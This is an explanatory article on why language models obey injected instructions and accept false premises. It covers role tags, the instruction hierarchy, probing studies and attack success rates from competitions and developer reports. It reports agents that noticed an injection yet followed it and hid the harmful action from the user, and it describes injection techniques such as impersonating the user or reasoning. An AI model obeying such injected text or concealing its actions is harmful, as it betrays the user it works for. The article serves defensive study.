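# Why language models accept injected instructions and false premises in long or noisy contexts

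## How a language model reads its input, and what counts as accepting it

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do agents, systems in which the model also searches the web, reads mail or runs code for a user. A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces the next word, including the developer's instructions, the user's question, any documents and the model's own earlier output. The model should take instructions from only some of that text, and not all of it is true. Models sometimes carry out a command in a document that the user only wanted summarized. They also sometimes answer a question as though a false assumption in it were true.

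A model can accept both an injected instruction and a false premise while handling a single email. Suppose a user asks an assistant to fetch and summarise a message from a colleague, Dana, who has moved a planning meeting to 14 May in Room 4. The message ends with a line, left over from an office joke, telling any AI that reads it to finish with a poem about tulips. The user, who has misremembered the date, also asks which room to go to on 12 May. The assistant should summarise the message, leave out the poem and point out that the meeting is on the 14th. It accepts the injected instruction if it writes the poem, and it accepts the false premise if it answers "Room 4" without correcting the date, which would send the user there two days early.

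### Tokens, layers and attention

Software cuts all the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and strings them together before the model reads it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the result as "a single continuous stream of tokens" that holds instructions, questions, retrieved pages and the model's own reasoning. Dana's news, the line about tulips and the question with the wrong date are all parts of that stream, so the model does not receive the email as an object separate from the question.

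The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists up through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. A hidden state is the list that represents one token at one layer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did most of their work in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* on Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. Near the bottom of the stack, the hidden state of "14" mostly reflects which token it is. Higher up, it can also reflect that "14" is a date, and that it is the new date of a meeting.

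That extra information comes from other tokens, and attention is the operation that fetches it. From each hidden state the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, three shorter lists that it gets by multiplying the hidden state by matrices learned in training. To update token i, the layer compares i's query with the key of every token j up to and including i:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

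oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives a large number when query and key match well. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the query list, keeps these scores in a workable range. The exponentials make every score positive, and dividing by their sum turns them into weights that add up to one. For example, if token i draws on three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output oᵢ is the average of the values under those weights, and the layer mixes it into token i's hidden state. A layer runs many of these operations in parallel, then processes each token on its own before passing the results to the next layer. After the top layer, the network converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the stream,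 and the process starts again.

The formula has no term for who wrote token j. A label marking the email as an email can change the attention weights only by changing the hidden states that the queries and keys are computed from, and the network has to learn during training to use that label.

In the formula, each token's hidden states depend only on that token and the ones before it. In the example, the user's question comes before the email, so the hidden states of "12 May" cannot contain any information about Dana's date, at any layer. The model can represent the conflict between the two dates only at tokens from the email onwards. Inside a model, "earlier" can therefore mean a lower layer or an earlier position in the text, and anyone who claims that a model does one thing before another has to specify which they mean.

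### Roles and the instruction hierarchy

Training a network only to continue text does not teach it whose instructions to follow. Developers teach it this by training it further on conversations in a fixed format. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly describes how the company's models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that identifies its source: system (OpenAI itself), developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool (the output of some program). Models that reason at length before answering have another role for that reasoning. In the stream the model reads, a tag marks where each message begins and gives its role. The application, not the model, sets each role. In the example, the user's request has a user tag, and the email has a tool tag because a mail program fetched it.

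Roles matter because some outrank others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Operating systems give programs different levels of privilege, and the paper proposed the same for language models: when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more privilege. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own fixed rules highest, followed by system messages, developers and users. Tool output and quoted text come last, labelled "No Authority". OpenAI has since reorganised the document, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command fundamentally the same.

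Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for the Claude models, covers a case very like Dana's. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but it should take into account that the email contains them. So an assistant may mention the line about tulips, but it should not write the poem.

"No authority" is a default, and a user can lift it. If the user had asked the assistant to do whatever Dana's message requested, writing the poem would have been reasonable. OpenAI gives the example of a coding assistant, which the user normally expects to act on the instructions in a project's README file. This makes the rule harder to apply than it looks, because whether an instruction in a file is binding depends on what somebody with authority asked for in that conversation.

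Models also have to learn this rule, and nothing in the network guarantees that they will follow it. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 text that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document.

### Injected instructions

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions from a source with no authority to give them. The command that the text places in the context is called an injected instruction. The line about tulips would count as prompt injection if the assistant obeyed it, whether or not it was meant as a joke.

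In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was supposed to translate a passage into French but instead followed an instruction inside the passage. It did so even when the prompt warned that the passage might contain such instructions. Soon afterward, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an old website flaw that lets text typed into a form run as a database command. In both cases, the programmer combines trusted instructions and untrusted text in one string. Databases can prevent this by receiving the command and the data separately, and Willison hoped for a similar fix in language models. By April 2023, he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the existing architecture, because the same attention operation runs over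 all the text even when tags mark which parts are instructions and which are data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took the same view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, writing that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data in a prompt.

In Goodside's examples, the user typed the injected sentence in their own message, which is called direct injection. Users have some authority over the model, so a user attempting a direct injection has to claim more authority than they have. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has authorised a car dealer's chatbot to offer the deals in a catalogue, and a user orders it to forget its instructions and sell a car for a dollar.

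In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in material the model reads. They pointed out that once an application fetches web pages or emails, someone who never uses the application can plant text in them. Microsoft's Bing Chat could at that time read whatever page was open in the user's browser, and they found that instructions on the page influenced it even when the user could not see them. The victim is often the user, who has done nothing unusual, rather than the developer, who is the usual victim of a direct injection.

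The distinction between direct and indirect injection is less clear when a user copies an email and pastes it into the chat. The words are still Dana's, but they now carry a user tag. Greshake and colleagues discuss pasted text among the ways of delivering an indirect injection. Ye and colleagues classify attacks by whether they arrive through the user or a tool, which would make pasted text a direct injection. No tag marks where the pasted text begins and ends, so the model has to judge. OpenAI asks it to infer those limits and to treat the text as if it were in quotation marks.

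### False and unsupported premises

The user's question about Room 4 contains a false premise, which is an untrue claim that a question or task takes for granted, but no stray command. By asking which room to go to on 12 May, the user assumes the meeting is on that date. The answers "Room 4", "Room 5" and "I don't know" all leave that assumption unchallenged. To dispute it, a reply must go beyond the question and say that the meeting is on another day.

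Accommodation means accepting what a speaker takes for granted as if it had already been agreed. This is usually helpful. If a user mentions "my manager", the assistant should accept that the user has a manager and carry on, because an assistant that demanded evidence would be tiresome to use. Accommodation is a failure only when the model has grounds to know that the assumption is wrong, as it does here, because Dana's date is in its input.

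An unsupported premise, by contrast, is a claim that the source text neither states nor implies, whether or not it is true. Suppose the user had asked which room Dana chose after the double-booking, when Dana's email doesn't mention one. There may have been a double-booking, and the user may know about it from another source. The model should therefore reply that the email doesn't mention a double-booking, not that there wasn't one.

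A premise is false if it is wrong about the world and unsupported if the text gives no basis for it, so a premise can be either or both. If nobody had double-booked anything, the double-booking premise would be both. If Dana had mistyped and the meeting were really on the 15th, a question about the room on the 14th would have a premise that the email fully supports but that is false. Catching an unsupported premise takes careful reading of the source, while catching a false one may also take knowledge that the source does not contain.

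### Where the failures meet, and where they part

In both failures, a piece of text influences the reply more than its source warrants. The remedies also overlap. OpenAI lists an instruction of unclear origin alongside a user who seems to have misremembered something, and in both cases tells the model to check with the user before doing anything consequential.

The source lacks something different in each case, though. The line about tulips lacks authority. It is a command, so it is neither true nor false, and fact-checking would not expose it. The date in the question is false, and the user's authority cannot make it true. A user can tell an assistant to write in French but cannot make the meeting fall on the 12th. The user outranks Dana's email on what the assistant should do, but the email is better evidence of when the meeting takes place than the user's memory is. A model that had learned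 simply to trust users over documents would leave out the poem and get the date wrong. Anthropic makes the same distinction by allowing Claude to trust the output of a well-established programming tool as information, but not to treat instructions in that output as commands.

### Three meanings of "accept"

Saying that the model "accepted" the poem or the date can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

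A model can accept content in three senses. It acts on the content when its output does what the content calls for or builds on what the content assumes. For example, it acts on the command by writing the poem, and on the date by answering "Room 4". It says a claim is true when it states the claim or agrees with it when asked. It represents a claim internally as true when its hidden states mark the claim the way they mark other claims it treats as true, and its later computation relies on that mark.

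A model can accept a claim in one of these senses without accepting it in the others. The assistant that answered "Room 4" might reply "No, on the 14th" if the user asked whether the meeting was on the 12th. A model writing a story set on a moon made of cheese acts on that premise without asserting it. The network may also represent the conflict between the dates somewhere in its layers and still produce "Room 4". A command has no truth value, so the saying and representing senses don't apply to it directly. The nearest equivalent is representing the command as coming from someone entitled to give it. Ye and colleagues locate the fault there and call it role confusion. Psychologists dispute whether people believe a claim in the act of understanding it. That dispute concerns the representing sense, as does the corresponding question about models.

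Researchers can establish acting and saying from the output alone. For representing they have to look inside the network.

### Reading a hidden state, and changing it

The simplest instrument is a probe, a small classifier that learns to read some property off hidden states. To build one for "this context contains an injected instruction", researchers run the model on many contexts with and without one, record a hidden state h from a chosen layer each time, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

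p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

comes out near one for the contexts with an injection and near zero for the rest. If the probe also sorts contexts that it did not learn from, then the information was there in the hidden state, in a form that a single weighted sum can extract.

It is less certain exactly what the probe has detected. Ye and colleagues wanted a probe that could identify which role a model assigns to a token. Ordinary conversations were unsuitable for training it, because user text both carries a user tag and sounds like a user, and the probe might learn either. So they wrapped each passage of web text in all five role tags in turn and trained on those, which left the tag as the only difference. A probe for truth has a similar problem, because it may have learned to detect familiarity if the true statements in its training set are also the more familiar ones.

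Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information it detects. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first recording whether the dates clash and the second how formal the reply should be, and the later layers read only the second. A probe could detect the clash without error, but changing the first number would not affect the reply. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, and later layers respond to some combinations of them and hardly at all to others. The information may also be stored at a token that later tokens give almost no attention weight.

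Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state, by replacing that state with one taken from other runs and observing the output. Wen and colleagues averaged the hidden states, at a given layer and at the last token of the prompt, from runs in which the model had resisted an injection. They substituted this average for the hidden state in a run where the model was complying, let it continue generating, and counted how often it now resisted. Any large enough disturbance might change the model's behavior, so they repeated the test with averages from harmless prompts, averages from other complying runs, and random noise of the same size. The effect of the original patch is evidence about its content only if it is clearly larger than the effects of these controls.

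In Qwen3-4B, a probe could tell injections from harmless prompts at least 80% of the time at every one of the 36 layers. Patching, which replaces the hidden state, changed the model's behavior very little up to layer 18, even though the information was already present in those layers. It had its largest effect at layer 24.

Patching finds places where changing the hidden state alters the outcome, but the network may have computed that outcome elsewhere. Wen and colleagues interpret layer 24 as a point where a signal from earlier layers passes through in concentrated form. A null result is also ambiguous, because patching one token leaves the other tokens' hidden states unchanged, and later layers can retrieve the original information from them.

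## How often models follow injected instructions

To measure how often a model follows injected instructions, researchers put an instruction somewhere the model will read it and check the output to see whether the model followed it. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which it did. Published rates for leading models released since late 2025 range from zero to above 90%, and differences in testing account for much of that range.

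### A public competition

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool in which members of the public tried to hijack AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded.

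Each of the 41 scenarios starts with an agent partway through a task for a user. The agent reads something an attacker partly controls, such as an email, a code file or a web page, and the contestant writes the attacker's part. In 18 scenarios the agent calls tools for jobs like shopping or home automation, in 15 it works on a software project, and in eight it operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The harmful action always resembles the task the agent was given. An agent sorting a user's email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses the deadline.

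In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply kept that action hidden from the user. A program checked the first condition, and a language model judged the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but its official attack success rate is 8.5% because cases where it told the user about the action did not count.

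That was the highest official rate. The lowest was 0.5%, for Claude Opus 4.5, followed by 1.0% for the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Contestants successfully attacked every model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents operating a screen and 2.5% for agents writing code. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding rate is lower because those scenarios used transcripts of real coding sessions, which may resemble the models' safety training.

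Anthropic proposed the competition, and other developers helped design or sponsor it. But contestants saw the models under random names, so they could not knowingly go easy on one.

The contestants had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organizers also asked developers to turn off any filters around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That claim seems too strong for a skilled attacker, because the rates average over all contestants, including beginners, and a small number of contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

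### What developers report for newer models

OpenAI reports direct and indirect injection separately. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks that OpenAI generated with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. It failed on an average of 3.77% of indirect attacks, and the related models Terra and Luna failed on 3.32% and 2.94%. OpenAI published figures for GPT-6 Sol in October. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so it failed on about 0.01% and 2.87% respectively.

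In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had resisted every attack in 129 scenarios in which it operated a web browser (The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls that model the company's most robust yet on an external benchmark of indirect injections. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it included.

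Even when no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios, the model's true failure rate could be about 2%. If the scenarios are a random sample of similar situations and the true failure rate is p, the model resists all 129 attacks with probability (1 − p)¹²⁹, which stays above 5% for any p up to about 2.3%. The result is still good evidence against a high failure rate on attacks of that kind.

In one email scenario from Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an automated attack that kept refining its attempts succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, SecurityWeek reported. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. In *FrontierBreach*, the security vendor PromptArmor claims that its benchmark is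 the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. That would mean the model is hard to hijack but not immune, although PromptArmor is promoting its own test.

Older benchmarks are less informative about strong recent models. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether agents that call tools follow instructions planted in the tools' output. InjecAgent, from the same year, sorts such attacks by the harm they do, and WASP and OS-Harm extended the testing to agents that operate a computer. The Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark drew on attacks from the public. The newest model with reported ART scores is Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for that model, a single attempt succeeded against it 0.1% of the time, compared with about 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's rate was still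 near zero after 100 attempts.

A score like that may reflect a model that resists injection better, or attacks that are out of date. Dziemian and colleagues argue that injection benchmarks become outdated even faster than capability benchmarks, and they plan to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models.

### Why the rates differ so much

Claude Opus 4.5 has at least five attack success rates, all from 2025 or 2026.

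| What the rate counts | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts in the competition | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Replays of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Single strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Competition scenarios that at least one attempt broke | 35% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Sets of 100 attempts in the Gray Swan benchmark | 63% | The Decoder |

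The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the Gray Swan benchmark figures, with rates as high as 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. All five rates are for the same model and differ by a factor of more than 100.

How often a model follows injected instructions in a fixed test depends heavily on which model the attacks were originally collected against. Almost none of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, the model most susceptible to replays, worked on Opus 4.5 (the rate rounds to 0%). A benchmark made only of those attacks would have made Opus 4.5 look immune. The 44 replayed attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

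An attacker who adapts doesn't have this limitation. Google's automated attacks, for example, use the target model's responses to improve the next attempt. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that the company makes these attacks as strong as it can because weak ones reveal little about how susceptible a system is. According to SecurityBrief US, Google DeepMind found that simple defenses sharply reduced the success of basic attacks but did less against adaptive ones. Dziemian and colleagues point to other work in which adaptive attacks got past defenses that had a reported attack success rate of 0%.

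Adaptive tests also differ from one another. Google's simulated attacker doesn't know which conversation the injection will appear in, so the same text has to work in many. The contestants in Gray Swan's competition could see the conversation and tailor their injections to it. Google's attacker has the harder task, but it can use software to search for text that works.

The large gap between direct and indirect attacks in OpenAI's figures reflects a difference between chatbots and agents. A chatbot mostly faces direct attacks from its own user. An agent also has to read material from strangers and use it to decide what to do next. It can't ignore an email if its job is to act on the contents. But OpenAI's two rates don't isolate this effect, because the direct and indirect tests used different attacks and tasks.

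Even among agents, the most dangerous setting varies by model. Most models in the competition had their highest rate in tool use, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had its highest when operating a screen, at 16.2% compared with 8.9% for tool use. Opus 4.5's rate was also higher when operating a screen, at 1.1% compared with 0.6%. A developer's figure for a web browser may therefore be a poor predictor of the same model's rate when handling email.

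Some rates are for a model alone, and others are for a model with extra safeguards. In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, attackers had succeeded by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them, according to VentureBeat. Letting a model reason before it answers may also help. With reasoning off, 35% of the replayed competition attacks worked on Kimi K2, compared with 30% with reasoning on. That is a single comparison, and the competition itself ran most models with reasoning off.

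### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all k attempts fail. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who tries 50 times has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of succeeding at least once.

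Repeated injection attempts aren't independent of each other. In the Gray Swan benchmark, 4.7% of single attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 4.6 without safeguards, VentureBeat reports a 17.8% success rate for a single attempt. With independent attempts, the rate would exceed 98% by the 21st, but it was 78.6% at the 200th.

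The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never works in the other nine. The average success rate is 2%, as before. At least one of 50 attempts will almost certainly succeed in the weak scenario, but all will fail in the others, so the overall success rate after 50 attempts is 10%, not 64%. In general, the curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as p rises, so whenever p varies between scenarios, the average success rate after k attempts is lower than the formula gives for the average p.

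The competition results are consistent with this. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and contestants had spread their effort evenly, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke only 35%. Some of that shortfall will be due to uneven effort, since contestants could choose which scenarios to attack.

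Later attempts can also be more likely to succeed, because attackers learn from near misses and reuse what works. One contestant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. For several models, successes came faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues think this may be when contestants discovered effective strategies. The success rate on first attempts can therefore underestimate the rate on later ones.

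Many of the winning attacks failed when the researchers ran them again on the same model, so an attack that fails once may work if it is repeated exactly. A test that runs each attack only once therefore gives a somewhat noisy result.

This dependence doesn't change the expected number of successes. If 10,000 agents each read one planted message and the success rate is 0.5%, the expected number of hijacked agents is still 50. Dependence does change how the successes are distributed, so they may all come from agents doing one vulnerable kind of task while the rest are safe. The formula for independent attempts can be badly misleading for someone attacking a single well-protected agent, but the plain success rate is more useful to someone who sends the same message to everybody.

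### Whether better instruction-following makes a model easier to hijack

Developers train models to follow instructions, and an injected instruction is still an instruction, so we might expect the models that follow instructions best to also be the easiest to hijack. Early results fit this expectation. When Debenedetti and colleagues introduced AgentDojo, the more capable models they tested tended to be easier to attack.

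Competence explains part of that pattern. A weak model may follow an injected instruction but lack the ability to complete the attacker's task. A test that counts only completed tasks will record this as resistance. As models improve, they complete more of the tasks they attempt, so the attack success rate can rise even if they are no more inclined to obey the attacker.

More recent results don't show the early pattern. Dziemian and colleagues compared the attack success rates of 13 models with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so the more capable models were, if anything, slightly less vulnerable. With so few models, this is weak evidence (p = 0.3). A standard 95% interval for this correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with more capable models being much less vulnerable or slightly more vulnerable.

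Comparisons between models from the same company more consistently suggest that more capable models are safer. Opus 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4.5, which did better than Haiku 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and harder to attack than Nova 1 Premier. The drops from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro and from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview fit the same pattern. But developers also train newer models more deliberately to resist injections, and these comparisons can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of capability.

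Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answer roughly 85% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly, but attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and the way its developer trained it affect its resistance to attacks more than its raw capability does.

However, the original claim was about following instructions, and GPQA Diamond measures scientific knowledge and reasoning. A direct test would run the same attacks on versions of one model that differ only in how well they follow legitimate instructions. The result would probably depend on what the training rewarded. Training a model to follow any instruction it encounters should make it easier to hijack, while training it to follow the user's instructions as it reads a document full of other people's should make it harder, provided that it can tell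 them apart.

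## Whether models can tell who is speaking

To follow only the user's instructions, a model must keep track of who gave each instruction. In the email example, the line asking for a poem about tulips has a tool tag. If the assistant writes the poem anyway, some step between the tag and the reply has failed.

Ye and colleagues believe that the model mistakes the line for the user's because it sounds like something a user would write, and that the tag does little to correct this. But the model might instead identify the source correctly and still follow the instruction, if training has not taught it firmly enough that tool output has no authority. It might hardly track sources at all, and resist only injections that resemble attacks from its training. Or it might rely on position instead of source, treating whatever comes first in the context as the developer's instructions.

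Each of these explanations could be partly true, and different models could fail in different ways, but the explanations call for different fixes. A clearer label would do little for a model that already identifies the source of the line correctly, and more training on which roles take priority would do little if the model attributes the line to the user.

### Role confusion

The evidence for role confusion comes from a probe that Ye and colleagues trained on identical text under different role tags, so it could not learn to identify roles by style. The probe gives each token five probabilities, one per role, that add up to one. A token with a user score of 90% has a hidden state much like those of text inside user tags.

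To check the probe on real dialogue, the researchers ran it over a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning on average, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the final answers. When the researchers deleted all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%, even though the probe had been trained only on tags and there were none left to detect. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

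A probe that has learned only to detect tags can respond to style only if the network represents tags and style in overlapping ways. Reasoning-like phrasing must therefore shift a hidden state in much the same direction as a reasoning tag does. When the phrasing and the tag conflicted, the phrasing had the larger effect.

Ye and colleagues imitated an indirect injection by moving the users' messages in 200 real conversations from user tags to tool tags. In the four models they tested, the messages still scored 76 to 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool text. If the tags had determined the hidden states, the user score would have fallen close to zero.

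Ye and colleagues then tested whether this confusion predicts obedience. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file elsewhere. The command was always the same, but the text around it came in 212 versions, some of which attributed the command to the user. They measured the user score of the command alone, before the agent had produced any output. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate rose almost steadily with that score, from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest. Versions that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set and all of the top 5% by user score. Even among those versions, a higher score went with a higher success rate, so the score helps predict success beyond what the surrounding text claims. They found a similar relationship for text that models mistook for their own reasoning.

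All four are open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may represent roles differently. The method also assumes that each role corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, because a linear probe can only find directions. The scores of 76 to 88% show that style moves hidden states along a direction that tags also use, but a model may also record the tag in a second direction that the probe misses.

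The link between the user score and obedience is weaker evidence of a cause than the smooth rise suggests, because the agent test varied the text and not the hidden states. Wording that raised the user score might also have made the command more noticeable or seem more relevant to the task, and either could have increased compliance by itself. Activation patching would be a more direct test because it could change the command's apparent role without changing the words.

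Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, ran an adapted role probe on two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. Their version scored how much a prompt's untrusted text resembled a system message rather than a user message. They used 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless prompts, and calculated the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Qwen, the chance was 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for failed ones. The gap was much smaller on Gemma, where the figures were 0.80 and 0.76.

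A probe trained to detect whether an injection was present showed the opposite pattern, scoring lower for successful attacks than for failed ones (0.64 versus 0.90 on Qwen, and 0.82 versus 0.98 on Gemma). Models apparently represent an injection most clearly when they go on to resist it. This is consistent with role confusion, but equally consistent with models resisting whatever they recognise as an attack. Gupta and Tembey also warn that the successful and failed attacks may have differed in wording, length or type. On both models, the best predictor of success was how far attention shifted away from the user's task (0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma).

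### Knowing the source and obeying anyway

A model may follow a lower-priority instruction to write a poem because it misidentifies the source, or because it identifies the source but disregards its rank. The output alone can't show which happened, and much of the evidence that models ignore the instruction hierarchy consists only of outputs.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, gave six models a formatting rule in the system message and a contradictory one in the user's message. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences and the user's message fewer than five. A program could check which rule the reply obeyed. The models could usually follow a single rule, succeeding 74.8 to 90.8% of the time. When the rules conflicted, the models obeyed the system's rule, on average, between 9.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) and 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of the time. Adding a sentence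 to the system message to insist on its rule helped most models, but the best result on the simple prompts was only 63.8%, for GPT-4o.

Some of this had little to do with who gave the instruction. All six models tended to write in lower case rather than capitals, and to give longer replies rather than ones of under five sentences, whoever had asked for them. If a model's tendency toward lower case is strong enough, it will seem to follow the hierarchy when the system message asks for lower case and the user asks for capitals, and to violate it when the requests are swapped.

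Replies in which the model pointed out the conflict are more informative, though they made up at most 20.3% of any model's replies. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest rate, and in those replies it obeyed the system's rule 30.7% of the time and the user's 37.7%. It noticed that the rules clashed but still didn't favour the system's rule, which had more authority. This looks like a failure to apply the ranking, although a model can notice that two rules clash without keeping track of where each came from.

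Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, studied the internal workings of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B using an enlarged version of the same test. For the first word of each reply, Zeng summed the contributions of each rule's tokens to that word's score through attention. In about 26% of the conflicts between system and user, one rule raised the score and the other lowered it, which Zeng takes as a sign that the network had detected the conflict. The system's rule prevailed in only about 11% of those cases.

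For comparison, Zeng put both rules in the user's message and described one as the choice of a large majority and the other as the choice of a minority. The rules pushed in opposite directions less often, in about 16% of cases, but the majority's rule then prevailed about 72% of the time. So the model could rank two sources when ordinary prose described them, but mostly failed to when only role tags distinguished them. Zeng concludes that the network detects conflicts between system and user but doesn't resolve them consistently. However, two contradictory rules could push in opposite directions even if the network didn't represent which one came from the system. A model that ranks sources by how the text describes them and neglects the tags is also roughly what Ye and colleagues would expect.

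Agents whose reasoning is visible provide stronger evidence that models can notice a problem and still go along with it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B that examined 634 turns in which the agent had just read an injection and a probe indicated that its hidden states had registered this. In 47.0% of those turns, the agent explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. An agent that remarks on a suspicious instruction has presumably not mistaken it for an ordinary user request, so role confusion is unlikely to explain every failure, at least in small models.

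### Recognising attacks instead of sources

A model that learns to refuse injections after training on thousands of them may have learned not to follow instructions in tool output, or it may have learned only what injections tend to look like. Standard tests can't be used to distinguish the two, because their attacks always arrive through a role without authority, so a model that refused anything resembling an attack, whoever sent it, would also get a perfect score.

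Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested this by changing where an instruction appeared. They wrote system messages that told a model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for specific investment advice, and added an instruction to lift the restriction. They put that instruction either in the user's message, which had no authority to lift the restriction, or in the system message, which did. A model that tracked sources should refuse far more often when the instruction came from the user.

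Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy work. Before the training, it refused 100% of the time when the instruction came from the user and 74% when it came from the system message. Afterwards, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. The training had nearly eliminated the model's sensitivity to the source, but a conventional test would have recorded only the 99.8%. The system messages were odd because they set a restriction and then lifted it, which could make refusing reasonable, but the model had complied with about a quarter of them before the training.

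This was a reconstruction of OpenAI's method, not a test of the company's own model. It shows that training against attacks can produce a model that recognises attacks but neglects where the text came from. It does not establish how far this applies to any particular commercial model.

### Position as a substitute for source

To rule out memorised attacks, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read either as material to work on or as a request. For instance, the system message might ask the model to label a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user's text might ask what would happen if humans could live forever. The correct reply is "Hypothetical", because the user's text is only material to label. After this training, the model withstood 90% of the attacks in an easy set, up from 10%, and 33% of attempts to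 hijack a password checker, up from 4%.

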